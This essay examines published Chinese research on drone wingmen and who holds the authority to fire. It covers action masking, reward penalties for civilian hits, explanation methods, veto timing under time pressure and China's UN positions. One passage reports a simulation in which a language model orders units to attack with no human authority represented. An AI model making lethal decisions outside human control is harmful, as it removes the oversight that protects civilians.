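The drones' routes also include some randomness to keep an opponent from working out their tactics, which makes the drones harder for their own pilot to predict. The pilot may know which enemy a drone is pursuing but not when it will get that enemy into its radar beam, which is when a hit becomes possible in this model.

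### What a learned policy can choose

Other researchers use reinforcement learning to train a drone's policy, the software that picks an action for each situation. The policy can only pick from a list that the engineers have written, so it can choose to fire only if "fire" is on the list.

Liu and colleagues describe a 2020 example in which Zhang Hongpeng and colleagues defined 36 manoeuvres and trained a neural network to choose among them. A network that chooses only manoeuvres can fly a drone into a good firing position, but a person or another system must decide whether to fire.

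The action lists of some other policies are less clear. Li, Han and Wang (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning With Application to Air Confrontation Intelligent Decision-Making*, apply deep reinforcement learning to teams of crewed and unmanned aircraft. They describe it as combining deep learning's ability to represent complex situations with reinforcement learning's ability to make decisions. It is unclear from this description whether those decisions include firing.

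Jiang, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *UAV Formation Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Decision Based on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a drone formation to fight at distances where pilots can't see their opponents. An early move may bring a benefit only much later, so it is hard for the software to learn which moves were good. They redistribute the reward to speed up learning. They report a win rate above 75% and say their method used training experience over 55% more efficiently than the method they compared it with.

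A win rate doesn't show whether the drone decided when to fire, because a drone can win by choosing its shots well or by moving well while a fixed rule does the shooting. The title of Lv, Wang and colleagues' paper, *The autonomous decision-making method for beyond visual range air combat*, doesn't show this either, because it doesn't specify which decisions are autonomous.

Lü and colleagues (2026) analyse the roles of crewed and unmanned aircraft in typical air battles and the information they need to exchange, but they don't say in the abstract which role includes the decision to fire. From this analysis they derive what the decision-making software has to do. Their architecture has one layer for these requirements, one for research on the technology and one for testing it in simulation.

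If "fire" is on the list of actions the drone's policy can choose, engineers can reserve it for the pilot by blocking it until he approves. Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 60% to "fire", 20% to "straight on" and 10% to each of two turns. While the block is in place, the policy still assigns 60% to "fire", but the software drops that option and scales up the rest, so the drone flies straight on with a probability of 50% and makes each turn with 25%.

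The drone's training has to include the wait for approval. If the simulated pilot approves every request at once, the drone never learns how to stay safe while it waits or what to do after a refusal. It might fly straight at an enemy whenever the real pilot takes time to decide.

The reward also affects how willing the drone is to fire. In a hypothetical example, engineers give the drone 10 points for destroying an enemy and subtract 2 for each missile it fires. Each missile has a 50% chance of hitting. If the target is certainly hostile, a shot is worth 3 points on average, so a drone that has learned well will fire.

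If the target may be a civilian aircraft and hitting one carries a 100-point penalty, a shot is worth taking only when the chance of a mistake is below about 5.5%, with the other numbers unchanged. If the penalty is 20 points, the limit rises to 20%. With no penalty, the risk to civilians matters only because hitting a civilian aircraft earns no points. Engineers therefore share in the decision to fire when they set the penalty, as they do when they set the weights in a fuzzy cognitive map.

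### A reason for the pilot or a decision

A neural network doesn't show why it chose an action. *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; in print 2026) presents a method meant to help pilots understand a drone's decisions. The method first looks for the moments in a stretch of flight when the drone made an important decision, using a dynamic Bayesian network to estimate how likely different intentions are over time.

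For each of those moments, the method uses Shapley values to calculate how much each input, such as distance or angle, contributed to the decision. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared gain among the players who produced it. Here, the inputs are treated as the players.

In an invented example, the policy's score for turning towards an enemy depends on two inputs:

| Inputs the policy has | Score for the turn |
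|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Distance only | 0.4 |
| Angle only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Distance adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes after the angle, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The angle adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after distance, which averages 0.4. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. A display could then show the pilot that the drone turned slightly more because of the angle than because of the distance.

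With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible combinations, so software usually has to estimate the values.

Xiong and colleagues then rebuilt the policy's set of inputs. They report that the policy performed as well as before and became much easier to interpret. They checked the explanations by removing inputs in simulation, which shows whether the information identified as important affects the drone's behaviour.

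The method explains the drone's actions to the pilot, but the abstract doesn't mention a point at which he can accept or reject the drone's choice. The method also identifies decisions from stretches of the flight path, so the drone may have begun to act before the explanation is ready.

The ten manoeuvres that Xiong and colleagues identify are also all movements: level flight, climb, dive, left and right turns, a half-roll into a dive, a barrel roll, a loop, a half-loop and a climbing combat turn. Each has its own pattern of changes in speed, direction and height. Firing a missile isn't among them and wouldn't necessarily produce such a pattern, so the method might need information from the weapon system to explain a shot.

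The explanation could help the pilot decide only if the drone showed it before firing and then waited. Like a readable fuzzy cognitive map, the explanation still wouldn't show whether the drone had identified the target correctly, and a hurried pilot might take a clear explanation as a sign that the drone was right.

### The answers side by side

For papers marked "abstract", the table relies on the published abstract, and "open" means that the abstract doesn't settle the point.

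| Paper | Is release a listed function? | Who holds it at the start? | What would shift it? | What happens on silence or a lost link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues, 2008 | Yes, as weapon authorization | The operator and his commander | Setting weapons to veto, in rare cases | Manual: no shot. Veto: the drone fires when time runs out |
| Liu and Zhang, 2010 (abstract) | Open; the drones bid for tasks | Open | Open | Open |
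| Wan and colleagues, 2014 (abstract) | Open; each target goes to a drone and a crewed aircraft | Open | Open | Open |
| *Human/unmanned-aerial-vehicle team collaborative decision-making with limited intervention*, 2015 (abstract) | Open | Open; the drone makes its own decisions | Open; the leader can intervene | Open |
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 (abstract) | Open; the drone makes attack decisions | Open | Open | Open |
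| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | No; hits depend on position and chance | Nobody | Nothing | Not modelled |
| Shi and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, as a launch that needs permission | The pilot | Nothing; the drone needs his permission to launch | Silence: the drone waits. Lost link: no separate rule |
| Zou and colleagues, swarm simulation | Yes, as an order to attack | The language model, or the unit's automatic response | Nothing | No pilot in the model |
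| Xiong and colleagues, 2025 (abstract) | Open; the ten listed manoeuvres are all movements | Open | Open | Open |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | No; attacks are tasks in a plan | Nobody | Nothing | Not modelled |
| Huo and Duan, 2026 (abstract) | Open; the paper is about formation control | Open | Open | Open |
| Lü and colleagues, 2026 (abstract) | Open | Open | Open | Open |

One way to group such schemes is by how they treat the decision to fire:

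- The pilot alone can release a weapon.
- Release is on the same scale as other tasks but is normally manual.
- The drone decides to attack and the pilot may intervene.
- The model fires, and nothing in it represents the right to do so.
- The model has no weapons.

Shi and colleagues reserve weapons release for the pilot, while Luan and colleagues put it on the same scale as other tasks. Under both approaches, the drone normally holds its fire until a human decides, but they differ in whether the rules ever allow an exception. A commander using Luan and colleagues' 2008 scheme could set weapons release to veto without changing the scheme's design, whereas Shi and colleagues' launch procedure would need a different third step.

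It is less certain that any of these papers lets the drone decide to attack while the pilot may intervene. The 2015 and 2017 schemes are the obvious candidates, but a drone that makes attack decisions may still need approval before it fires, so neither scheme is yet good evidence that Chinese engineers have proposed giving the drone the final decision.

Simulations that include weapons fire without representing who has authority over it fall into two groups. In Zou and colleagues' simulation, a language model orders units to attack, so software makes the decision. Liu and colleagues' 2023 simulation includes no decision to fire, and geometry and chance determine hits. Calling both "autonomous firing" would mistake a simplification in Liu and colleagues' model for a proposal about who should fire.

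Zhou and colleagues' planning model doesn't fit the list well either, because it assigns attacks without representing the shot.

No rule in the table moves weapons release from the pilot to the drone in response to pilot overload. Such a rule would be easy to write, since the software that hands over routes could hand over weapons in the same way. The 2008 paper comes closest to allowing a shift in flight, since its rules, read strictly, would let a weapon move to veto during the mission.

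### What aircraft designers and diplomats have written

Yang Wei, the chief designer of China's J-20 fighter, published an article on future fighters in 2020. According to the state-run newspaper Global Times, he discussed how a fighter's autonomy relates to teamwork between humans and machines, and how crewed aircraft relate to unmanned ones. The newspaper's account includes nothing from him about who should decide to fire.

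Yang based his discussion on the OODA loop, a model of combat by the American strategist John Boyd in which a pilot observes, orients himself, decides and acts. Yang argued that combat beyond visual range had become the main form of air fighting and that information now mattered more than manoeuvre. As an example, he wrote that Turkey's old F-4E fighters, once fitted with a modern radar and cockpit, could beat the newer Su-27 at long range.

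This view of air combat can support arguments both for and against letting a machine decide whether to fire. A machine may complete the loop faster than a person. But at long range nobody can see the target, so it is more important for the pilot to check the drone's identification against his own sensors.

Four years later, Wang Haifeng (2024), in *Development of high performance collaborative combat UAVs*, reviewed how relations between humans and machines have changed as military drones developed. He treats the balance between autonomy and cooperation as a design choice, like the balance between distributed and centralised forces or between performance and cost. His abstract doesn't mention human control of firing. His interest in autonomy isn't evidence against such control, because a drone can be autonomous without having the authority to fire.

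The Chinese government has addressed autonomous weapons more directly at the UN talks in Geneva. Its 2018 position paper described lethal autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout their task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what people expect of them. In a 2022 working paper, it called weapons with such features unacceptable but accepted highly autonomous weapons that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time. This distinction depends on continuing control, not on whether a person approves each shot. Shi and colleagues' drone, which waits for permission to launch, therefore follows a stricter firing rule than the distinction requires. A drone at the veto level might also be acceptable while its link works, but it would be hard to say that people could still suspend it once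 the link had failed.

### Whether a hurried approval is control

A pilot who approves a shot in two seconds may not have checked anything. Critics of human consent as a safeguard can argue that his approval is then only a formality. The law and the chain of command would treat the decision as his, even though the drone had in effect made it.

The simulated fight by Liu and colleagues suggests how little time a pilot might have to approve shots. The red drones shot down three of the four blue drones within 12 time steps, or 36 seconds if a step lasted three seconds, as in the paper's first test. Suppose each hit had needed the pilot's approval, with the three requests arriving when the hits occurred. He takes 25 seconds to check a target and can check only one at a time, so the three checks would take 75 seconds.

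| Request | Arrives at | The pilot checks it | A 20-second veto period would end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | From 0 to 25 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 2 | 18 seconds | From 25 to 50 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 3 | 36 seconds | From 50 to 75 seconds | 56 seconds |

If the three drones need the pilot's permission to fire, they all wait until he has finished checking their targets. If they fire unless he vetoes within 20 seconds, all three fire before he has finished. Time pressure therefore affects both kinds of control, but it weakens the veto more.

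Waiting for permission also delays the attack. The third drone gets its answer 39 seconds after asking. If the two sides are flying straight at each other at the top speeds in the paper, they close about 21 km in that time, roughly a third of the drones' attack range. The pilot will be tempted to check faster. At ten seconds per target he would have no queue, but he might miss a mistake he would have caught in 25 seconds.

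When a weapon can't be released without the pilot's approval, a pilot who is confused, busy or cut off can stop a shot by doing nothing, and even a hurried pilot can refuse if something looks wrong. These protections are real, but the critics are right that a pilot may approve a shot without considering it carefully, so requiring approval provides less protection than the phrase "human control" suggests.

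Engineers can also give the pilot more time by letting him make part of the decision earlier. He could check a target while the drone is still approaching and authorise an attack on that target alone for the next minute. The drone would then choose the exact moment to fire. This works best if the drone can track the target throughout and the approval lapses if it loses the target.

Experiments would have to establish how long pilots need to check a request. Researchers could have pilots handle requests in a simulator and include some with the wrong target. If pilots reject most of the wrong requests, their consent is a useful safeguard, but if they approve nearly all of them, the approval step is mainly a formality. Shi and colleagues' test couldn't show which is true because its clock was paused.

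### How much open papers reveal about classified systems

Shi and colleagues' simulated drone requests permission before it fires, but a Chinese wingman in service may not. The air force could use a different rule and never publish it. Rules of engagement and weapon settings are among the things armed forces most often keep secret, so the open literature is likely to be weakest on this question.

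Secrecy also makes omissions harder to interpret, since Liu and colleagues may have left out the decision to fire because they couldn't discuss it. According to Global Times, Yang's article didn't mention China's own fighter development.

Explicit rules, such as those of Luan and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, are better evidence, but they show only what the researchers considered reasonable and were able to publish. The 2024 rule is somewhat stronger evidence because engineers at an aircraft maker helped write the paper, but their test was a research demonstration, not a description of a Chinese combat aircraft.

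Watching the aircraft wouldn't settle the question either, because whether a drone waits for approval may depend on a software setting that an outsider can't see in a photograph or video of an exercise. The same drone could need permission on one mission and have a veto period on the next. To find out, an analyst would need the operating rules, or records of what the drone did when its pilot refused, stayed silent or lost contact.
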